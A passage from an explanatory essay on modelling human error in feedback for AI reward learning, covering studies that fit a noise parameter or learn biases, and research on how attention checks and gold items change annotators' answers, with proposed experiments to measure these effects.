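People also make systematic mistakes, and β describes only how noisy their choices are. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected later rewards, people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of a route, and optimists who overestimated their chance of a good outcome. Fitting β helped with the first two biases. When the simulated people had both of these biases, a robot with β set to 1 lost 37% of what it could have gained over random behaviour, compared with 11% for the fitted β and 5% for an exact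 model of the biases.

Fitting β brought no improvement for optimists. The fitted value varied more from one assigned goal to another, so a β measured on some goals was a poor guide to the next. This makes sense, because an optimist's shortcut past a tile looks reckless if the tile is costly but sensible if it is harmless. With extreme optimism, the formula also fitted the behaviour about equally badly for every goal the researchers tried, so the robot had no good way to choose among them.

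Extreme short-sightedness caused a similar failure even though β was stable and the formula fitted well, because nearly every goal fitted equally well. Finding the same β on several assigned tasks therefore doesn't show that the method will recover an unknown goal.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven real people, each with five assigned sets of point values. They fitted β to four sets and used it to infer the fifth, then repeated this for every set. The results depended on the kind of feedback:

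| Feedback | Difference between fitted β and a β of 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Fitted β better (p = 0.02) |
| Comparisons | No clear difference (p = 0.34) |
| Computer chooses which to ask for | Fitted β better (p = 0.0001) |

The demonstrations were deliberately hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and their marker kept sliding if they did nothing. For comparisons they had unlimited time, and the screen showed how long each route spent on each colour, so they made few mistakes. Comparing AI responses is rarely that easy, so annotators may still need calibration for comparisons. Seven people are also too few to show how much β varies across a workforce.

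### Learning the bias itself

If one number can't describe a bias, researchers can try to learn what kind of bias it is. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that treating a systematic bias as noise could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias often helped considerably, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Their noise model used a fixed β of 10, so some of the poor performance may have come from overconfidence, which a fitted β would have reduced.

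They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far enough ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed, so an observer learned almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. An observer who knew the drivers were short-sighted could use this difference to infer how much they valued speed.

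In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases without specifying them in advance. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An AI system that assumed the student overvalued short-term rewards might conclude that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so they could write it again.

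In the experiment, simulated people moved through mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people were of twelve kinds: a perfect planner, five planners with different biases, and a noisy version of each of these six. For each kind, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards to imitate the person's planning. Then, for 1,000 other mazes, they searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's moves.

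The table shows how much of the best possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, with averages for the noisy and noise-free people calculated from the published results:

| Method | Noise-free people | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes random noise | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
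| Network that starts from perfect planning and adapts, with no known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network with neither known rewards nor a starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Using known rewards gave the best average, but only by about three points over a network that started from perfect planning and adapted to each person. The network was also an imperfect planner. For noise-free people, an exact calculation that ignored their biases did better than the network that had learned them. Shah and colleagues conclude that, with the networks of the time, the network's own errors hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. But the exact calculation did very badly with most of the noisy people, so it would be a risky choice for real people.

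The network with neither aid shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves in new mazes, while the network trained on known rewards predicted 62%, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A reward model could likewise predict annotators' choices well but misrepresent the reasons for them.

The method also required far more data than researchers could collect from a person. Each of the 7,000 examples included what the simulated person would do on every square of the maze. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different areas of life.

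### Teaching people a goal before they compare

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) assigned people goals and studied their comparisons. Participants first played a game in which they drove a delivery van. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the trip, and each move cost a dollar or two in petrol. These amounts were part of the game, and every participant was paid the same $5. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives.

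Teaching participants the goal was difficult. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for scoring too low on a test of the rules, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a drive that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

The sheep pairs were control items with a strict pass mark. If each person saw ten of them (an invented number) and lapsed on 10% of all pairs, 40% of people would fail at least once. Among people who had passed the test, a similar share (41%) failed the control items, so many of those excluded may have understood the game and made a single slip.

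Knox and colleagues also tested whether they could predict people's choices better by including a lapse rate, the share of answers assumed to be random. Christiano and colleagues had assumed a rate of 10%, but Knox and colleagues fitted the rate to their data. Including it made no difference to three decimal places, whichever formula they added it to.

This doesn't show that lapses were rare. Adding a lapse rate to a model improves its fit mainly when people get easy questions wrong, and the researchers had already removed everyone who failed the easiest ones. On close pairs, a lapse looks like any other misjudgement, as it does in a perception experiment with no easy stimuli.

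The formula's assumption about what people were comparing mattered more. The usual formula adds up the rewards within each short clip. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues proposed scoring each clip by its regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available. On their measure of prediction error, the usual formula scored 0.620 and regret scored 0.573, compared with 0.693 for a 50/50 prediction. A researcher who calibrated β with the usual formula would have counted some sensible choices as mistakes, even though everyone knew the goal.

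### From assigned goals to a person's own values

Ghosal and colleagues assigned all five sets of point values in their study, including the one used as a test. The study therefore shows that β can carry over from one assigned goal to another, but not that it carries over to what people want for themselves. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a goal into someone's head.

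People pursuing an assigned goal may err less than usual because they don't have to work out what they want. In the tile game, the point values stayed on the screen. Annotators who compare two replies to a grieving person have to decide how to weigh honesty against comfort, and may weigh them differently an hour later. A β measured in the tile game leaves out this uncertainty.

They may also err more. People often take more care over choices that affect them, but both studies paid a fixed amount or an hourly rate, so participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. Their own values can also interfere. If a researcher tells annotators to reward brevity alone, some may still avoid choosing a short but cruel reply, and the researcher would record this genuine preference as an error.

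The difference could also vary by subject, as β did for recipes and drug doses. If annotators had a β of 2 on assigned tasks and when judging accuracy, but 1 when judging kindness, a developer who used 2 for both accuracy and kindness would give kindness half the weight it should have.

Researchers can't easily check for this, because they have no independent record of what a person values. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly for that reason. They point out that asking people to describe their goals wouldn't solve the problem, since researchers would still have to assume something about how biases affect the descriptions.

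Moral and aesthetic judgements are harder still to calibrate. A researcher can tell people to choose whichever policy saves the most lives and measure how accurately they apply that rule. But their accuracy is weak evidence of how reliably they decide whether saving the most lives is the right rule, or whether one poem is better than another. People can even disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

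A partial test is to let people study their choices at length and take back any they regret, first for an assigned goal and then for their own. If, on pairs they found equally difficult, they took back 5% of their choices for the assigned goal and 20% of their choices for themselves, the assigned task would probably understate their ordinary error rate. If the two rates were similar, that would be encouraging, but it would not rule out mistakes that people stand by after careful thought.

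## How control items change the answers people give

The methods described so far assume that control items don't change how people answer the ordinary questions. But a control item can make people suspicious, slow them down, change how common they expect an answer to be, or show them which answers their employer wants.

In *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) explain why an attention check that changes people's answers could be worse than carelessness. Careless answers tend to be random, so their effects partly cancel out as evidence accumulates, but the check would push answers in the same direction in every study that used it. It would also mainly affect people careful enough to notice it, whose answers researchers keep.

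### Suspicion

People learn from trick questions, such as the one that seems to ask about sports, that a survey may contain traps. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It’s a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on “Tricky” Tasks*, ran two online experiments in which people answered a trick question either before or after a reasoning task. The first experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, but many people think of 100 first. The second experiment used probability problems. In both experiments, people scored higher on the reasoning task if they had already seen the trick question.

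The extra care may also cause errors. *It's a Trap! The Influence of Instrumental Manipulation Checks on Response Non-Differentiation* (Sunderrajan, 2014) describes an unpublished study by Hauser and Schwarz that included two general knowledge questions. One falsely assumed that the ark belonged to Moses rather than Noah. The other was an ordinary question whose obvious answer, Switzerland, was correct. After a trick question, people made fewer errors on the Moses question but more on the Switzerland one. They may have become more likely to suspect a trick without getting better at telling whether there was one. An annotator made suspicious in this way might catch more false claims in polished AI responses but also reject more true ones.

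Ordinary survey questions seem less sensitive. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior exposure to instructional manipulation checks does not attenuate survey context effects*, gave 798 Mechanical Turk workers one survey and 396 another, with a trick question at the beginning or the end. The surveys contained twelve tests of how question design affects answers. In one, 49% of people said the government should ensure adequate housing when that answer came first, but 36% did when it came last. If the trick question made people think harder, this gap should have been smaller when the trick question came at the beginning.

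The twelve tests gave no clear evidence that the position of the trick question mattered. Two were unusable because the expected effect did not appear even when the trick question came last. Of the other ten, only one showed any sign of a difference (p = 0.075). If the ten tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 54% of the time.

The researchers calculated that they had a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in the larger survey and an 82% chance in the smaller one. These figures apply to a simple difference between people who saw the trick question first and people who saw it last. But six of the ten usable tests measured whether the trick question changed the size of another effect, such as the housing gap. This requires subtracting one difference from another, which doubles the standard error. By a rough calculation,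 the chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations falls to about 55% in the larger survey and 30% in the smaller one, so the results rule out large changes better than modest ones.

Kung and colleagues also found no clear effect in two experiments with a total of 816 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants rated 24 statements about their behaviour at work, such as whether they help colleagues who have been absent, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one experiment, some participants saw two instructed-response items among the statements. In the other, some answered a trick question before rating the statements.

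| Type of check | Average score with the check | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response items | 5.64 | 5.54 |
| Trick question | 5.33 | 5.29 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the first experiment could have missed a shift of up to about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers also tested whether people with and without checks seemed to interpret the statements the same way, and found a difference for only one statement in one experiment. In each experiment, they dropped 21 people who failed the checks. They couldn't do the same in the groups without checks, but the overall pattern didn't change when they kept the people who failed.

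Suspicion may change answers only when a question looks like a possible trick. Hauser and colleagues suggest that reasoning puzzles invite suspicion because the first answer that comes to mind is wrong and people can find the right one by checking. People usually have nothing to check when they give an opinion. Kung and colleagues note that the statements they used were mostly simple and concrete, and that attention checks might matter more for complex or ambiguous ones.

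Experience could also explain the null results. Mechanical Turk workers see so many checks that those who had not yet reached one in the study may have been as wary as those who had. However, Kung and colleagues report that the effect Hauser and Schwarz found did not depend on how familiar people were with checks.

A single experiment could settle the matter by randomly placing a trick question before puzzles, plain factual questions and opinion questions. It would need enough people to detect whether the trick question's effect differs across the three types. If the first explanation is right, trick questions should affect annotators more when they compare the accuracy of AI responses than when they compare tone.

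### Wanting to look good

A check also reminds people that someone is watching. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tested whether such reminders make people give more flattering answers. They studied warnings instead of checks, but one of their warnings told people that the survey contained simple questions to test whether they were reading. They randomly assigned 1,168 Americans to one of four messages or to none, and everyone then answered two trick questions:

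| Message | Passed the first trick question | Passed the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 64% |
| Warning about test questions | 66% | 79% |
| The same warning, with a promise of anonymity | 63% | 77% |
| Request to commit to reading carefully | 46% | 76% |
| Promise to show how their opinions compare with the nation's | 39% | 69% |

The pass rate rose sharply between the two questions even among people who saw no message. The second question may have been easier, but the first may also have taught people what to look for.

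None of the messages changed the average number of socially desirable answers, such as claiming to have voted. But among the most educated people, the request for commitment and the promise of a comparison each raised that number by about 0.4 out of seven. Educated people do vote more, so these answers could have been more accurate. Clifford and Jerit checked this against official records. Of 565 people who had not voted in 2010, 34% said they had. Among college graduates, the promise of a comparison raised the rate of these false claims by about 31 percentage points.

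Less educated people tended to become more accurate, which helps explain why the averages hardly moved. The correlation between education and voting was 0.22 in the official records, 0.13 in the answers of people who saw no message, and as high as 0.42 in the answers of people who saw one. A researcher who compared only the averages would have concluded that the messages were harmless.

The warning about test questions was the closest of the four to an actual check. It improved attention most and had no clear effect on the number of socially desirable answers. The promise of a comparison did not improve attention, so its effect on those answers probably came from people worrying about how they looked rather than reading more closely.

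### Slower answers

In reaction-time experiments, people respond as fast as they can to a stimulus. Catch trials show no stimulus, so the right response is to do nothing. Researchers have assumed that more catch trials make people more cautious. *The influence of catch trials on response caution* (Lerche and Janczyk, 2023) tested this with data from an earlier study and a new experiment that varied the share of catch trials.

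They used a diffusion model, which resembles the model of the rats that listened to clicks. It divides performance into three parts:

- Drift rate measures how quickly evidence builds up.
- Threshold separation is the distance between the two limits that trigger a decision. A cautious person sets them further apart and waits for more evidence.
- Non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the stimulus and pressing the button.

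A higher share of catch trials consistently lengthened non-decision time. The results were less clear for the other two parts, including threshold separation, which should have increased if catch trials made people more cautious. Lerche and Janczyk used simulations to rule out that the model had attributed a change in one part to another. They suggest that people who see more catch trials get less practice at the main decision, which could make them slower to take in the stimulus or make the response.

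A slower answer is therefore not necessarily a more careful one. If annotators slow down after control items are added, the people running the platform could easily take the delay as a sign of closer reading. A delay of this kind would hardly matter when annotators compare AI responses, which takes far longer than pressing a button, but the same caution applies whenever timing is used to measure care.

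### The mix of items

Control items also change how often people see items that call for each answer. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching for rare targets, such as airport baggage screeners, miss a disproportionate share of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments have raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40% or more just by making targets rarer. People remain about as good at telling targets from other items, but they demand stronger evidence before they report one.

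In 2018, Levari and colleagues found that when people sorted items from a continuous range one at a time, and examples of a category became rarer, people widened the category to include items they would previously have left out.

Caruso and colleagues attribute the difference largely to feedback, meaning that someone tells people whether each answer was right. With feedback, people learn from a long run of confirmed "no" answers that targets are rare, so they become reluctant to say "yes". Without it, they may doubt their idea of what counts as a target and accept weaker examples.

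Studies of medical images have found part of this pattern. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When the target lesions were rare, feedback made the volunteers more reluctant to report one. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and perhaps reversed slightly. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Caruso and colleagues compared experts with novices at spotting cancerous blood cells. When the cells were rare, feedback made both groups more reluctant to report them. Without feedback, neither group's standard for reporting them shifted significantly.

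Suppose annotators label 1,000 posts, of which 50 (5%) are harmful. The platform mixes in 118 obviously harmful gold items and explains the right answer to anyone who misses one. Harmful content now makes up 168 of 1,118 items, or 15%.

Suppose that each post gives an annotator an impression of harmfulness, x. For harmless posts x varies around 0, and for ordinary harmful posts around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. An annotator who wants to make as few errors as possible labels a post harmful when x exceeds

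threshold = 3/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3

Here p is the share of harmful posts the annotator expects. The first term is the midpoint between the two kinds of post. The second term raises the threshold when harmful posts are rare, because a borderline post is then more likely to be harmless.

| Share of harmful posts the annotator expects | Threshold | Harmful posts labelled harmful (of 50) | Harmless posts labelled harmful (of 950) |
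|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 35 | 6 |
| 15% | 2.1 | 41 | 18 |

The measured share of harmful content rises from 4.1% to 5.9%, although the ordinary posts are the same. Annotators would get almost every gold item right at either threshold, so the change would not show in their scores.

The total number of errors rises from 21 to 27, but annotators also catch six more harmful posts. A platform that considers a missed threat much worse than a false alarm might prefer this result. Wolfe and colleagues later produced such a shift on purpose. They inserted short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback among longer runs with rare targets and no feedback. People became more willing to report targets and stayed that way after the bursts ended. An entrance quiz full of harmful examples could have a similar effect on the work that follows.

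Without feedback, the same gold items might lower the measured share. In an extreme case, an annotator always labels as harmful the worst 15% of the items they see. Without gold items, that would be 150 of the 1,000 ordinary posts. With 118 obviously harmful gold items added, the annotator would label 168 items harmful, but 118 of those would be gold items and only 50 would be ordinary posts. Real annotators would probably shift much less.

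### A test with crowd workers

Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, varied the mix of gold items in a real task. They randomly assigned 255 Mechanical Turk workers to five versions of a job judging whether products matched a search. CrowdFlower ran the job and, as usual, explained workers' mistakes to them and removed inaccurate workers. Workers first took a quiz of 20 gold items, then saw five more for every 20 ordinary results.

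In the test data, the right answer was "not matching" for 83% of results. The gold items ranged from 8% "not matching" to 84%. The middle column below is an estimate calculated from the published accuracy figures:

| Gold items with the answer "not matching" | Ordinary results that workers labelled "not matching" | Average worker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 64% | 69% |
| 23% | 66% | 71% |
| 47% | 69% | 75% |
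| 56% | 72% | 76% |
| 84% | 75% | 79% |

Workers chose "not matching" more often on other items when it was the right answer to more of the gold items. Their individual accuracy also rose, because the gold items then resembled the real data more closely. But anyone who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 83%, more than the average worker in any group.

Le and colleagues recommend an even mix of gold answers because the majority vote was most accurate (88%) in the group with the most even mix, compared with 85% in the group whose mix matched the real data. That difference is weak evidence, since only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the training. The steady trend across the five groups is more convincing. But some of that trend may reflect which workers remained, because the share who passed ranged from 72% to 93% and the quizzes may have removed different kinds of worker.

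An even mix can also mislead annotators when one answer is rare. In the harm-labelling example, it would make harmful content look far more common than it is. Telling annotators the true share of harmful content could help, though they might still trust their own experience more.

### Recognition

Gold questions have proved recognisable in practice. If annotators recognise a share r of them and answer those perfectly, but err on a share e of everything else, their measured error rate is

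(1 − r)·e

If annotators have a true error rate of 8% but recognise half of the gold items and answer those correctly, their measured error rate is 4%. The measured rate would keep falling as they learned to recognise more gold items, even if their other work stayed the same. It could also fall while their other work got worse, if a bonus led them to save their effort for the gold items.

An error like this has little effect on the basic correction, but a company that uses the measured rate to decide whether its data are good enough would think its annotators twice as reliable as they are.

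Better disguised control items are harder to recognize and raise less suspicion. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, warn that existing attention checks may bias the experiments they are meant to protect. They propose asking factual questions about a short passage on public policy, which looks like the rest of the survey. Disguise can't remove every effect, because annotators who know that gold questions exist may still wonder whether each item is one.

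### Conformity

An annotator who loses pay over a gold question learns which answer the company expects, and may give that answer next time without believing it. For example, if 30% of annotators prefer response B, and a third of them switch to A after losing a bonus on a similar pair, reported support for B falls to 20%. Annotators then score better on gold questions and agree with one another more often, so the data appear to have improved even though a third of the people who prefer B no longer say so.

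There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Under threat of being blocked, the workers in Le and colleagues' experiment moved towards the answer that was common among the gold items, but they might have been learning the guidelines, guessing the most likely answer or hiding their own judgement. The task also had right answers, according to the retailer's experts, so the workers were partly supposed to follow the gold. Clifford and Jerit show that some people will give a false answer that makes them look good, but their messages did not penalise anyone for holding the wrong opinion. To measure conformity, researchers would need to compare what annotators report under a penalty with what they report when their answers have no consequences.

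### Experiments that would measure these effects

A company can measure most of these effects by randomly varying how it uses control items and comparing annotators' answers to the same ordinary questions:

| What the company varies | What the comparison shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators receive control items at all | The overall effect of control items | No measured error rate for the group without them |
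| Whether the items come before or after the ordinary questions | The effect of having just seen one | Careless annotators finish before anyone can screen them out |
| How often each answer is correct among the gold | Shifts in the threshold | Extra gold for rare answers, and some labels collected under a distorting mix |
| Whether annotators receive feedback | Learning from the gold | Some annotators keep making mistakes that an explanation would have corrected |
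| Whether a wrong answer costs money | Effects of the penalty, including conformity | Less reason for some annotators to work carefully |

To measure the total effect of control items, the company has to compare annotators who get them with annotators who neither get nor expect them. Changing only the position of the items lets the company keep checking everyone, but it misses any effect of expecting a check. Whichever comparison it uses, the company should include everyone it assigned to each group, even people who fail the checks.

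These experiments need many labels. A company would need about 2,300 independent labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift from 4.1% to 5.9% in the harm-labelling example. Labels from one person are not independent, because some annotators are stricter than others. If each person labels 100 posts and the correlation between one person's labels is 0.02, the company would need about 70 people per group.

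Testing whether annotators recognise gold questions requires a different method, because recognition changes their answers to the gold itself. Experts can check a random sample of ordinary items chosen after annotators have answered them, so nobody can know in advance which items will be checked. If annotators err on 8% of these items but on only 4% of equally difficult gold, they probably recognise some of the gold. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 550 items of each kind, or roughly 28 hours of expert time at three minutes per ordinary item. A cheaper test is to keep introducing new gold questions and compare them with old ones of similar difficulty. If annotators make fewer mistakes on the old questions than on the new ones, they have probably learned the old ones.

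To test for conformity, the company could randomly penalise half of its annotators for wrong answers to gold questions, then ask everyone to judge a new set of pairs anonymously, with no gold questions and no effect on pay. If the penalised annotators agreed with the majority more often than the others while the penalty applied, but not in the anonymous round, they were probably hiding their views. If the difference persisted, the penalty may have changed how they judge the responses. The anonymous round costs extra pay. It also removes a reason to be careful, so the company should repeat some pairs to check that the answers have not simply become more random.
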